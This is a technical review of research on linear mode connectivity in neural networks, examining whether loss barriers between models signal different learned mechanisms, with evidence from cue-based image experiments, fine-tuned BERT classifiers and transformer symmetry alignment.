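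In this experiment, barriers and changes of mechanism occurred together for both architectures and all three datasets. The result supports the conjecture but has at least one other explanation. A large learning rate moves the weights a long way, which could separately produce a barrier and a change of mechanism. The pairs with the same mechanism had mostly moved a short way, so the absence of a barrier between them is less surprising. A better test would be to fine-tune at a large learning rate on images that still have cues, so that the weights move far but nothing in the training images favors a change of mechanism. The conjecture predicts that any barrier there would disappear under the right reordering.

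Lubana and colleagues also cite Juneja and colleagues' work on fine-tuned text classifiers as support from a different kind of data. The next section covers that work.

### Forcing a barrier during fine-tuning

If a barrier separates different mechanisms, training a network to have a barrier between itself and its old weights should change its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues tested this with a method called *connectivity-based fine-tuning*. It begins with a network C that relies on a cue and uses a small set of clean images, without the cue, to train a new network θ. The method minimises a sum of three terms:

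L(clean images; θ) + L_B + (1/n) L_I

The first is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean images, and n is the number of classes. The second, L_B, creates a barrier:

L_B = average over t of |1 − L(images with cues; (1 − t)θ + tC)|

This term is smallest when the networks on the line between θ and C have a loss of 1 on images with cues. Without this target, the method could keep raising the loss indefinitely, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The method draws t from a bell curve centred on the middle of the line and cut off at its ends.

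The third term, L_I, makes the network treat images with and without cues alike. For each class, it averages the network's representations just before the output layer, once over the images with cues and once over the clean images. It then sums the squared distance between the two averages over all classes.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images and kept 2,500 clean ones for fine-tuning. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning at two learning rates, with retraining only the last layer, and with retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 when 60 per cent of the original training images had cues:

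| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Randomised cue | Randomised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate (0.01) | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate (0.001) | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

When the cue is misleading, accuracy is 23.6 per cent after medium-rate fine-tuning and 73.4 per cent after connectivity-based fine-tuning. When the image is random and only the cue is informative, the connectivity-based method scores close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Its accuracy hardly depends on the cue, and it loses less than two percentage points on clean images. Training a new network on the 2,500 clean images alone gives only 47.5 per cent, so the method keeps much of what the original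 network had learned about the objects.

The method works less well on CIFAR-100. When 60 per cent of the original images carried cues, accuracy was 42.7 per cent without a cue, 65.0 per cent with a correct one and 36.4 per cent with a random one, so the network still used the cue to some extent. When 90 per cent did, the network classified 46.0 per cent of randomised images correctly, while one that ignored the cue would get about 1 per cent right.

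Lubana and colleagues take the method's success as further support for the conjecture. To separate the effects of its terms, they also trained networks without one or the other. On CIFAR-10 with 70 per cent cue data, removing the barrier term barely changed accuracy on randomised cues, from 72.3 to 72.1 per cent. But the network trained without that term still benefited from a correct cue, with 90 per cent accuracy against 69.2 for the full method. The barrier term mattered much more on CIFAR-100 with 60 per cent cue data. Without it, accuracy on randomised cues fell from 36.4 to 17.5 per cent, and accuracy on randomised images rose from 14.6 to 81.6 per cent.

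These comparisons show that the barrier term helps, but not that it helps because of the barrier. The term acts on the whole line, including points so close to θ that a loss of 1 there on images with cues means θ also does badly on them. Under the stated distribution, about one in six values of t falls in the fifth of the line nearest θ. The term's gradient with respect to θ also has a factor of 1 − t, so these points influence θ more than equally steep points further away. The method therefore directly penalises good performance on images with cues, which could discourage reliance on the cue even if barriers had no special link with mechanisms.

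An experiment without the invariance term fits this explanation. On Dominoes with 70 per cent cue data, the network reached 74.6 per cent accuracy without a cue but only 28.2 per cent with a correct one. It had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the right answer, or in Lubana and colleagues' description, had become anti-correlated with it. It therefore still depended on the cue, as the original network did. The original network must also have made some use of the objects, because 30 per cent of its training images had no cue. If neither network is invariant to changes in the cue or the image, the formal definition counts them as mechanistically similar, even though a training term was designed to put a barrier between them. This would be a counterexample to the conjecture if the barrier remained after the best possible reordering, which the barrier term does not check.

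### Whether a curve can join different mechanisms

Besides the conjecture about straight lines, Lubana and colleagues state a proposition about curves. They claim that, given enough surplus units, a continuous path without a barrier joins any two minimisers of the same loss, even if the two use entirely different mechanisms. If this is right, finding a curved path without a barrier is no evidence about whether two models use the same mechanism, and only the straight-line test might provide any.

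Lubana and colleagues' proof relies on a theorem by Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. In the smallest network that can fit the data perfectly, reordering the units of one perfect solution gives many others, which are isolated points in weight space. According to the theorem, adding a single unit to each layer joins all these points into one connected set. Lubana and colleagues reason that the theorem must also cover pairs of solutions with different mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on the distribution of the data.

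This proof is open to objection because the theorem assumes that there is only one solution at the smallest size, apart from reordered copies, which compute the same function and therefore have the same mechanism. If one of the smallest networks could fit the data using shape and another using background, the theorem would not apply. The proof therefore excludes the case that the proposition is about. Lubana and colleagues leave this assumption out when they restate the theorem.

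They also cite a second theorem, which avoids this problem because it does not assume a unique solution. Nguyen (2019) proved in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* that for some very wide networks, the set of all weight vectors with a loss at or below any given level is connected. All the perfect solutions then lie in a single valley, whatever mechanisms they use. But the theorem requires far more than one extra unit per layer. For N training examples, the first hidden layer must have 2N units, and no later layer may be wider than the one before it.

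Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced the requirement to N + 1 units, where N is the number of training examples, and noted that with only N units the sublevel set can be disconnected. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this requires a layer of 50,001 units. The proposition is therefore sound if "enough surplus units" means more units in one layer than there are training examples. There is no valid proof that one additional unit per layer is enough for solutions with different mechanisms.

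For networks of ordinary size, the evidence for curved connections comes from the experiments. Lubana and colleagues searched for curves of the form

(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B

where A and B are the two networks and M is a third set of weights that controls how the path bends. They trained M by repeatedly picking a random point on the curve and reducing the loss there. This produced good paths between networks with different mechanisms on data like those used in the search. On the other versions of the test data, however, the paths did not keep performance steady.

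"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" defines a stricter relation than the absence of a barrier on ordinary data. This relation, *mechanistic connectivity*, requires a path to have no barrier on the data from any of the chosen interventions. None of the paper's curves between dissimilar networks met this standard. The mechanism changes somewhere along such a curve, even though the loss on ordinary data stays low. A model whose training follows a low-loss curve could change its mechanism in the same way.

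### How the choice of interventions affects the conjecture

Mechanistic similarity is relative to a list of interventions. If the list contains only shape and background, two boat classifiers that ignore the background count as similar, even if one uses the sails and the other uses the photographer's watermark. Neither the definition nor the conjecture specifies how long the list should be, although its length can change whether two models count as similar.

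With a short list, many pairs of networks count as similar. The conjecture then predicts that none of these pairs has a barrier after the right reordering, which is quite likely false for some of them. With a very long list, small differences in what two networks respond to would make almost every pair dissimilar. The conjecture would then be nearly always true, but a barrier would provide little information, because we could predict a difference in mechanism without measuring anything. The planted cues avoid this problem by fixing one important difference in advance. An experimenter who compares checkpoints of an ordinary run must choose the list, and should do so before looking for a barrier.

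The definition also ignores how strongly a network depends on a feature. If changing the background lowers one network's accuracy by 5 percentage points and another's by 50, neither is invariant to the background, so the two count as similar if they are invariant to the same other interventions. In addition, a trained network's loss rarely stays exactly the same after an intervention, so researchers must choose how large a difference to treat as a change. A different threshold can change whether two networks count as similar.

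Another limitation is that two networks with the same invariances can have different circuits, like the table of sums and the rule for modular addition in the first section. The conjecture predicts no barrier between such a pair. A barrier that no symmetry could remove would count against the conjecture, so an experimenter could not also use the conjecture to infer from that barrier that the circuit had changed.

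Applying the conjecture to such a case would require an intervention to which the two networks respond differently. The obvious difference is that the table fails on sums missing from the training data, but whether an example was in the training data is not one of the factors that generate the example.

### Symmetries and more recent evidence

It is hard to show that no symmetry of the architecture can remove a barrier. A layer with 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than a thousand digits, and finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Lubana and colleagues match units layer by layer according to how similarly they respond to the same images. If a barrier remains after matching, the two models may use different mechanisms, or the procedure may have missed a better order.

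Many networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. Lubana and colleagues argue that such symmetries are unlikely to matter much, because training tends to produce solutions in which the layers have balanced weights and so reaches only a tiny fraction of the rescaled copies. This argument does not apply to reordered copies, because random starting weights make every order equally likely.

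That argument may not hold for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that their components have symmetries beyond the reordering of neurons, and that accounting for these can reduce or eliminate barriers. A barrier that remains between two transformers after reordering is therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it would be for simple networks.

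*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) shows how large barriers can be when nobody corrects for symmetries. The study compared every pair among 50 transformers trained on a number theory problem, each about 99 per cent accurate. At the worst point on the straight line between two models' weights, accuracy was on average 55.6 percentage points below 100 per cent. This gap ranged from 18 to 89 points across the 1,225 pairs, so no pair was linearly connected. The paper nevertheless describes the models as functionally equivalent.

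This result refutes the cruder rule that any barrier in raw weights implies a difference in mechanism. It is not clearly a counterexample to the conjecture, because the researchers did not reorder or rescale any units before averaging, and they attribute the barriers to the symmetries of the architecture. The conjecture would be in doubt if barriers remained between these models after a thorough search over symmetries and the models also had the same invariances.

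Barriers also depend on the width of the networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that averaging the weights of two networks worked steadily better as the networks were made wider, until the average performed as well as the originals without any reordering of neurons. Two networks could therefore have a barrier between them while wider versions trained on the same task have none. Unless the wider networks also learn more similar mechanisms, the size of a barrier partly reflects width.

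*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also offers some indirect support. It examined the top singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, and found that they closely matched between networks with no barrier between them. It then added random perturbations early in training, before these directions had settled. With larger perturbations, a barrier appeared between the final networks and their top singular vectors no longer matched.

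The paper suggests that averaging two networks that share their strongest directions does little harm because those directions matter most for performance and averaging mainly affects the weaker ones. This would link barriers to a network's internal organisation, which is closer to the circuit sense of "mechanism" than anything in the experiments with cues. However, the perturbations could have caused both effects separately, and networks with different singular vectors may still rely on the same input features or carry out the same computation.

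## Fine-tuned text classifiers that fall into separate basins

Juneja and colleagues compared text classifiers that had the same starting weights, training data and settings, and differed only in random seed. Some pairs still had a barrier between them, and the models on either side tended to make different mistakes. The researchers did not build differences in mechanism into the networks, as was done in the experiments with planted cues, or use the large learning rate that accompanied some of the barriers in those experiments.

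### The models and the diagnostic data

The classifiers are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is first *pre-trained* on a large body of text, from which it learns general patterns of English. To make a classifier, researchers add a small output layer, the *classification head*, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. In the two main tasks, the random seed determined the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

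The first task is natural language inference, in which a model trained on examples from the MNLI dataset classifies whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat." All three sentences contain the words "dog", "scared" and "cat", so a model that only checks for shared words would wrongly classify the last sentence as following from the first.

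A diagnostic set called HANS contains sentence pairs that expose this shortcut and two others:

- *Lexical overlap*: accept any second sentence made of words from the first.
- *Subsequence*: accept any unbroken run of words from the first.
- *Constituent*: accept any complete phrase or clause of the first. "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains the clause "the dog barked", but does not imply it.

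Juneja and colleagues mostly used the HANS pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that always takes the shortcut scores zero on them.

The second task uses Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions that people have marked as duplicates or not. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words reordered in ways that can change the meaning, as in "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris".

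Each task had 100 models. McCoy and colleagues had trained the MNLI models for earlier work, and Juneja and colleagues trained the QQP models themselves.

### From pairwise barriers to clusters

Juneja and colleagues first picked the five best and five worst MNLI models on the lexical-overlap pairs. Lines between a good model and a bad one tended to cross a barrier in ordinary MNLI loss, while lines within either group did not. They then extended the comparison to all 4,950 pairs of models:

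1. For each pair, they measured the loss at 11 evenly spaced points on the line, using 512 random examples of ordinary data, and calculated the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line.
2. They treated the gaps as distances and used *spectral clustering*, which gives each model coordinates that place models with small gaps between them close together, then divides the models into groups.
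3. For each model, they subtracted its distance to the centre of one cluster from its distance to the centre of the other. The result is close to zero for a model near the boundary.

These steps don't use the diagnostic data, so the clusters could have been unrelated to the diagnostic scores. Juneja and colleagues found a correlation of 0.674 between a model's position between the two centres and its accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs (ignoring the sign, which depends on the order of subtraction). Position accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in accuracy. They got the same clusters with 256 examples instead of 512. Gaps in training loss predicted accuracy slightly better, with a correlation of 0.695.

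The comparison measure was *sharpness*, which is how far the loss can rise when the weights move a very small distance. Its correlation with accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs was only 0.242, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance. Sharpness was worth testing because some researchers have linked flat minima to better performance on new data, and because a barrier might appear simply because one of the two models sits in a steep-sided minimum.

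The table gives each cluster's average scores, including scores on a third task, CoLA, in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed duplicates and false ones. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary data (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
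| HANS lexical overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary data (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary data (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources (Matthews correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The smaller MNLI cluster contains 12 of the 100 models. The larger cluster is three times as accurate on the lexical-overlap pairs, but both clusters score below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Models in both clusters therefore usually use the shortcut, though those in the larger cluster use it less often.

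Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Their main evidence is that models in the larger cluster tend to do worse on the constituent pairs. They reason that a model has to recognise clauses to use the shortcut those pairs test for.

This description does not fully fit the results. Every word of a clause also appears in the sentence that contains it, so a model that relied only on shared words would get the constituent pairs wrong too. The clusters behave differently, but it is less certain that the names given to their mechanisms are accurate.

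The boundary between the clusters is also gradual. Models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one, and Juneja and colleagues found no stark division between the gaps within clusters and those across them. They identified the clusters from a pattern across thousands of pairs of models. Comparing two checkpoints from either side of a transition gives only one gap, and its size would not reliably show whether the pair crosses a boundary.

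### Permutations and curved paths

Juneja and colleagues checked whether permutation symmetry caused the barriers by applying a matching method by Ainsworth and colleagues to the neurons within each attention head (one of several parallel parts of a layer in a transformer such as BERT). They found that the neurons already matched without reordering. This is plausible because all the models started from the same pre-trained weights.

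The result makes permutation symmetry an unlikely cause. This is also encouraging for comparisons between checkpoints of one run, because they share even more of their history. But the result does not rule out other transformer symmetries as causes.

The clusters are separate basins only when models are connected by straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found bent paths between models from different clusters that kept the ordinary loss nearly constant, but the loss on the lexical-overlap pairs rose to a peak along these paths.

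### Movement between clusters during training

To test whether the models in the smaller cluster only needed more training to reach the larger one, Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110 (the end of training). Some models in the smaller cluster that were near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, and some switched. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap a run, and that a model's final strategy may be predictable before training ends.

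This is the closest the study comes to comparing checkpoints of one run, but the lines still connect models from different runs. A model's position depends on its barriers with the other 99 models at the same stage, so it can change because the other models have moved. To infer a change of mechanism from barriers, we would need to measure the loss along the line between a model's own checkpoints at steps 15,000 and 34,110.

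The models that switched clusters would be the best test of whether clusters correspond to strategies. If they do, a model's answers on PAWS-QQP should change as it crosses the boundary, and a loss barrier should separate its checkpoints from before and after. The published plot shows each model's position at the three stages against its *final* PAWS-QQP score, so it shows where the models moved but not whether their behaviour changed on the way.

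The claim that basins trap runs also has limits. The standard BERT recipe lowers the learning rate steadily after a short warm-up, so all the models move less towards the end and would switch basins less often even without a trap. But the falling learning rate would not explain why central models moved closer to their centres. Early prediction is also uncertain, because the first of the three checkpoints comes 44 per cent of the way through training. The results do not show whether the clusters already existed in the first few thousand steps, when the models had only just left their common starting point.

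### Ordinary performance and distance

The clusters differ in ordinary performance as well as in diagnostic scores. On MNLI, a model's position correlated more strongly with ordinary accuracy (0.737) than with results on the lexical-overlap pairs (0.674). Juneja and colleagues found a larger difference on QQP, where the correlation was 0.859 for ordinary F1 and 0.642 for PAWS-QQP. The barriers may therefore separate better models from worse ones, and diagnostic scores may vary with cluster only because better models do better on most tests.

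For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues reasonably reply that the clusters differ in more than general quality. All 12 models in the smaller cluster score at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the lexical-overlap pairs, but the best of them is only 1 standard deviation below the larger cluster's mean on ordinary data. Models that do well on the constituent pairs also tend to do worse on ordinary data, which would be odd if general quality were the only difference. The comparison is somewhat biased in the sceptic's favour, because the gaps and the ordinary scores come from the same validation set.

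The reply is weaker for QQP, where the clusters' average PAWS-QQP scores differ by only 0.012 and the individual scores overlap. Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the QQP clusters. A gap in ordinary performance could come from a difference in mechanism, or from two models using the same mechanism, with one applying it less accurately.

The straight-line distance between the models' weights is another possible explanation. When Juneja and colleagues clustered models by this distance instead of by barriers, the correlation with diagnostic scores was 0.600 on MNLI and 0.852 on QQP. This was slightly weaker than the correlation for convexity gaps on MNLI and considerably stronger on QQP. The researchers suggest that the basins may force models apart, but also raise the possibility that distance is the property most closely tied to a model's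 strategy.

The barriers might simply reflect how far apart two models are. Juneja and colleagues found that distance generally rises more steeply with the convexity gap within clusters than across them. This is some evidence that barriers reflect more than distance, but the difference was not stark. Checkpoints from before and after a transition are also some distance apart, so to show that a barrier between them is unusual, an experimenter would need to compare it with barriers between equally distant checkpoints from a part of the run without a transition.

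### The third task and the RoBERTa exception

The grammar task, CoLA, provides much less evidence. Its examples, such as the acceptable "Betsy buttered the toast" and the unacceptable "Betsy buttered at the toast", come from linguistics papers, and the diagnostic examples come from a different set of papers. Juneja and colleagues trained 48 models that differed only in data order, and a single model accounted for all the large convexity gaps.

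The isolated model had the best score on the diagnostic examples and an average score on ordinary ones. This fits the idea that a barrier indicates a different strategy, and here performance on ordinary examples can't explain the result. But even if barriers had nothing to do with strategy, this model would have had about a 2 per cent chance of coming first among the 48. On the other two tasks, by contrast, the smaller cluster did worse on unfamiliar examples.

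A more serious exception is RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, with slightly different objectives and settings. After fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa models did much better on the lexical-overlap pairs, scoring roughly 70 to 80 per cent. They showed no clear clusters, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models.

So barriers of this size can exist even when models do not divide into groups with different strategies. The RoBERTa models could still differ in ways that HANS does not test, so the barriers could still reflect different mechanisms. But without the clusters, the results do not show what the barriers mean, and an experimenter who measured one between two RoBERTa models would have little reason to infer that their strategies differ.

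Barriers also depend on how fine-tuning begins. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classification head alone before fine-tuning the whole BERT network, the gaps became much smaller and the strong clustering disappeared, but the distribution of scores on the lexical-overlap pairs shifted only slightly. Barriers and strategies may be only weakly related, or the procedure may have kept runs out of the smaller cluster. That cluster held only 12 per cent of the models, so losing it would not change the overall distribution much.

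### The length of pre-training

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa may arise because BERT's pre-training stopped too early. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of pre-training length by pre-training a RoBERTa model from scratch and saving checkpoints along the way. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on MNLI with different random initialisations, then measured accuracy along the line between the copies.

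Accuracy on the line dropped less for later checkpoints. With ordinary fine-tuning, it did not drop for checkpoints pre-trained for more than 6,250 steps. Connectivity also improved with pre-training when fine-tuning trained only small inserted modules, called *adapters*. In separate experiments with T5, another pre-trained language model, ordinary fine-tuning produced well-connected copies even when each copy saw a different half of the training data.

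These results support the idea that pre-training helps, but they do not explain BERT's barriers very well. Qin and colleagues estimate that 6,250 of their steps take about 5 per cent of the compute used to pre-train BERT. If that much pre-training is enough to remove barriers on MNLI, it is odd that fully pre-trained BERT still has them on the same task.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because Qin and colleagues used a less sensitive test. They report accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent and set no threshold for a significant drop. The convexity gaps between BERT models on MNLI reached only about 0.16 in loss, which might lower accuracy too little to notice on that scale.

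They also ran each experiment only three times. With clusters of 88 and 12 models, about 21 per cent of random pairs contain one model from each cluster, so three random pairs would include no such pair about half the time. If the new RoBERTa models had formed clusters like BERT's, the experiment could easily have missed the clusters.

Qin and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned copies on diagnostic data, so their results cover connectivity but not strategy. They found that two copies of T5 move further apart as fine-tuning continues, which may partly explain why BERT models in different clusters became less well connected over time.

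### Path dependence

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, combines these findings into a broader claim about path dependence, which means that incidental details of training, such as the random seed, affect the outcome. According to the post, BERT's pre-training stops well short of convergence, the point at which further training would bring little improvement, and its fine-tuned copies end up with different mechanisms. RoBERTa and T5 are pre-trained for longer, and their fine-tuned copies end up with similar mechanisms.

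The post extends this to the largest language models of its time. These typically saw their training data only once, so they were also far from convergence, and fine-tuning them would be path dependent. The proposed explanation is that longer pre-training makes one set of features clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it. If so, smaller models trained on more data, such as LLaMA, should give more consistent results than GPT-3.

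The post presents this testable hypothesis as speculation, written in about two hours. The evidence for it is weaker than the summary suggests. Juneja and colleagues report that the RoBERTa models have barriers similar in scale to BERT's and only lack clusters, but the post treats these models as linearly connected. Qin and colleagues also found an early improvement, when their model had barely begun pre-training by BERT's standards, which is hard to reconcile with convergence as the deciding factor.

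The step from connectivity to mechanism has a further problem, because the post attributes to Lubana and colleagues the converse of their conjecture. Even if all fine-tuned copies of a model were connected, their actual conjecture would not imply that the copies generalise in the same way.

### Newer language models

BERT, RoBERTa and T5 were already a few years old in 2022 and are very small by the standards of 2026. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), which proposes a way to merge models during continued fine-tuning, gives two reasons to expect fewer barriers between fine-tuned versions of large modern models. The versions share a long training history and differ only by a final update, and the models have many more weights than they need. The paper acknowledges that neither reason guarantees the absence of a barrier.

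More recent experiments suggest that whether a barrier appears still depends on the task. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compared adapters trained on English examples with adapters trained on the same task in another language. It found a barrier on the line between them for mathematics problems, but not for natural language inference or question answering. Because the training languages differed, the comparison does not test the effect of random seeds alone. Without diagnostic data, it is also unclear whether the mathematics adapters solve problems in different ways.

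*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) found a path connecting language models trained with two different optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight changes. The path had a small loss barrier on text like the training data, but on other text its loss was lower than expected from the losses at its endpoints. Juneja and colleagues had seen a similar fall in diagnostic loss between models that rely on shared words. However, the path between the two optimisers' solutions is curved, so it provides no evidence about barriers on straight lines.

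A closer test of whether the BERT result holds for current models would need many fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seeds, diagnostic data that distinguish the models' strategies, and loss measurements along the line between every pair of models. For the QQP models, fine-tuning 100 copies took around 500 GPU-hours, and each full set of comparisons took another 114. A large language model would need much more compute, although adapters would reduce the amount needed for fine-tuning.

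## Why a barrier can appear when the mechanism has not changed

Two checkpoints can compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier between them. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and let its *margin* be its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. In checkpoint A, the margin comes from a single path of L connections in a row, all with the same positive weight w. A signal of 1 enters the path and each unit passes on the value it receives, so the margin is w^L, which we take to be 10. In checkpoint B, a second path performs the same computation, from the same input to the same output, through different units. The connections on the second path have weight w, and those on the first have weight zero.

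Halfway between the checkpoints, every connection on both paths has weight w/2. Each path contributes 10 × 2^(−L), so the margin is

2 × 10 × 2^(−L) = 10 × 2^(1 − L)

The binary cross-entropy loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which gives these values at the midpoint:

| Connections per path (L) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

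The loss at A and B is 0.00005 in every row. There is no barrier at L = 1, because the margin is the sum of two weights and averaging doesn't change that sum. Longer paths multiply their weights, and averaging halves each weight, which shrinks the product by more than the second path can make up for. At L = 8 the loss is almost 0.69, the loss of a network that guesses. This is an extreme case of the shrinking internal values that Jordan and colleagues corrected by rescaling. The averaged network still gives the right answer in every row, so there is a barrier in loss but not in accuracy.

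Now suppose that the second path uses a new mechanism, so that the first path detects the shape of a boat and the second detects the water around it. Both features have a value of 1 on ordinary photographs of boats, so every number in the table stays the same. The loss along the line therefore can't show whether an old computation has moved or a new one has replaced it. A picture of a boat on a lawn would distinguish the two cases, because the second path would respond to it only if that path detected the boat's shape.

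If the computation has only moved to a different path, reordering B's units so that both checkpoints use the same path makes A and B identical, which removes the barrier. When L is 2 or more, reordering also removes the barrier if the mechanism is new. After reordering, the checkpoints differ only in which feature feeds the first unit. Halfway between them, that unit receives half its signal from the shape and half from the water, which adds up to the full signal on ordinary photographs.

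### Reordering the units

Permutation symmetry makes such cases possible in almost any network. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁, adds a list of constants b₁ and applies the activation function to each unit separately, and that the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, the following changes leave the network's function as it was:

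W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The first two changes put the units in a new order, and the third rearranges the next layer's input weights to match. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 such reorderings for ResNet-50.

To test how much of a barrier can come from the order of a network's units alone, Entezari and colleagues made copies of one trained network with the units randomly reordered and measured the barriers between them (reported in Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*). These barriers had a similar distribution to those between networks from separate runs. The copies compute the same function by the same circuit, so a barrier in raw weights between two separately trained networks is no evidence that their mechanisms differ.

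Entezari and colleagues also conjectured that order explains nearly all such barriers. In the formal version that Jordan and colleagues give, a sufficiently wide network has a set of solutions that training reaches with high probability, and reordering can make the barrier between any two of them small. To test this, one has to find a good order. Ainsworth and colleagues propose three methods:

- *Activation matching* pairs the units that respond most alike to the same data, as Lubana and colleagues did. Fast algorithms solve this exactly, one layer at a time.
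- *Weight matching* pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights and needs no data. The best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, so the method improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. This usually takes between seconds and a few minutes.
- The third method starts from weight matching and then adjusts the order by training, with the aim of reducing the loss of the network at the midpoint. It gives the lowest barriers but takes far more compute.

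With these methods they reordered the units of two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 so that no barrier remained between them, which they believe was the first such result. Width was important. According to *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024), the networks were 32 times the standard width, and a barrier remained between narrower ones after weight matching. Zhan, Li and Wu provide some theory for this pattern in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*. For two-layer networks in a simplified setting, they prove that the barrier after reordering approaches zero as the width m grows, with an upper bound proportional to m^(−1/2). This bound halves each time the width quadruples.

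A barrier can also remain because weight matching and activation matching do not minimise the barrier itself. In addition, Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training does not seem to find them. They conclude that connectivity depends on how training selects solutions, not just on the architecture.

### The further symmetries of transformers

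Transformers have symmetries besides reordering. An attention head determines how much one position in the input draws on another. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the first position and another called a key for the second, and the score for the pair is the dot product of the two lists. The matrices W_Q and W_K, which produce the queries and keys, affect the scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M^(−T), where M is any invertible matrix and M^(−T) is its inverse transpose, therefore leaves every score unchanged. The matrices that carry information out of the head have a similar symmetry.

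*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes two others. All layers read from and write to a shared list of values, the *residual stream*. After some rewriting, the normalisation in these networks rescales this list by its overall size, which a rotation does not affect. One can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing the output. One can also split an attention head, or a unit with a piecewise-linear activation function, into several that each carry a share of the original's contribution.

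The paper's *learned matching* uses these symmetries. It starts from weight matching, then trains the reordering and rotation to minimise the loss of networks near the middle of the line. This changes the second model's coordinates but not its function. On CIFAR-10, the barrier between small image transformers fell from 1.69 to 0.45 when the method could only reorder the stream, and to zero when rotations were allowed.

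Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied similar methods to publicly available models, including the Pythia language models. Their *dual learned matching* also uses the symmetries inside attention heads and transforms both models instead of one. The first three rows of this table come from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* and the rest from Li and Shen:

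| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | – |
| Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 | – |
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| Large image transformer, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

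For the pre-trained models, weight matching made almost no difference, and for the larger Pythia model the barrier rose slightly, but the better searches removed between 90 and 97 per cent of the barriers. A researcher who tried only weight matching might have wrongly concluded that the barriers were real.

Li and Shen prove that transforming both models adds no freedom, because the two transformations can always be combined into one. Yet transforming both models (dual matching) gave lower barriers than transforming only one with the same method, for example 0.82 against 1.05 for a medium-sized image transformer, so the improvement must come from an easier search. A barrier that remains after alignment is therefore only an upper limit on the barrier that the best alignment would leave, and a better algorithm may lower that limit. The remaining barrier was much higher for OLMo-7B, a larger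 language model, than for Pythia models of about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of optimisation could be responsible.

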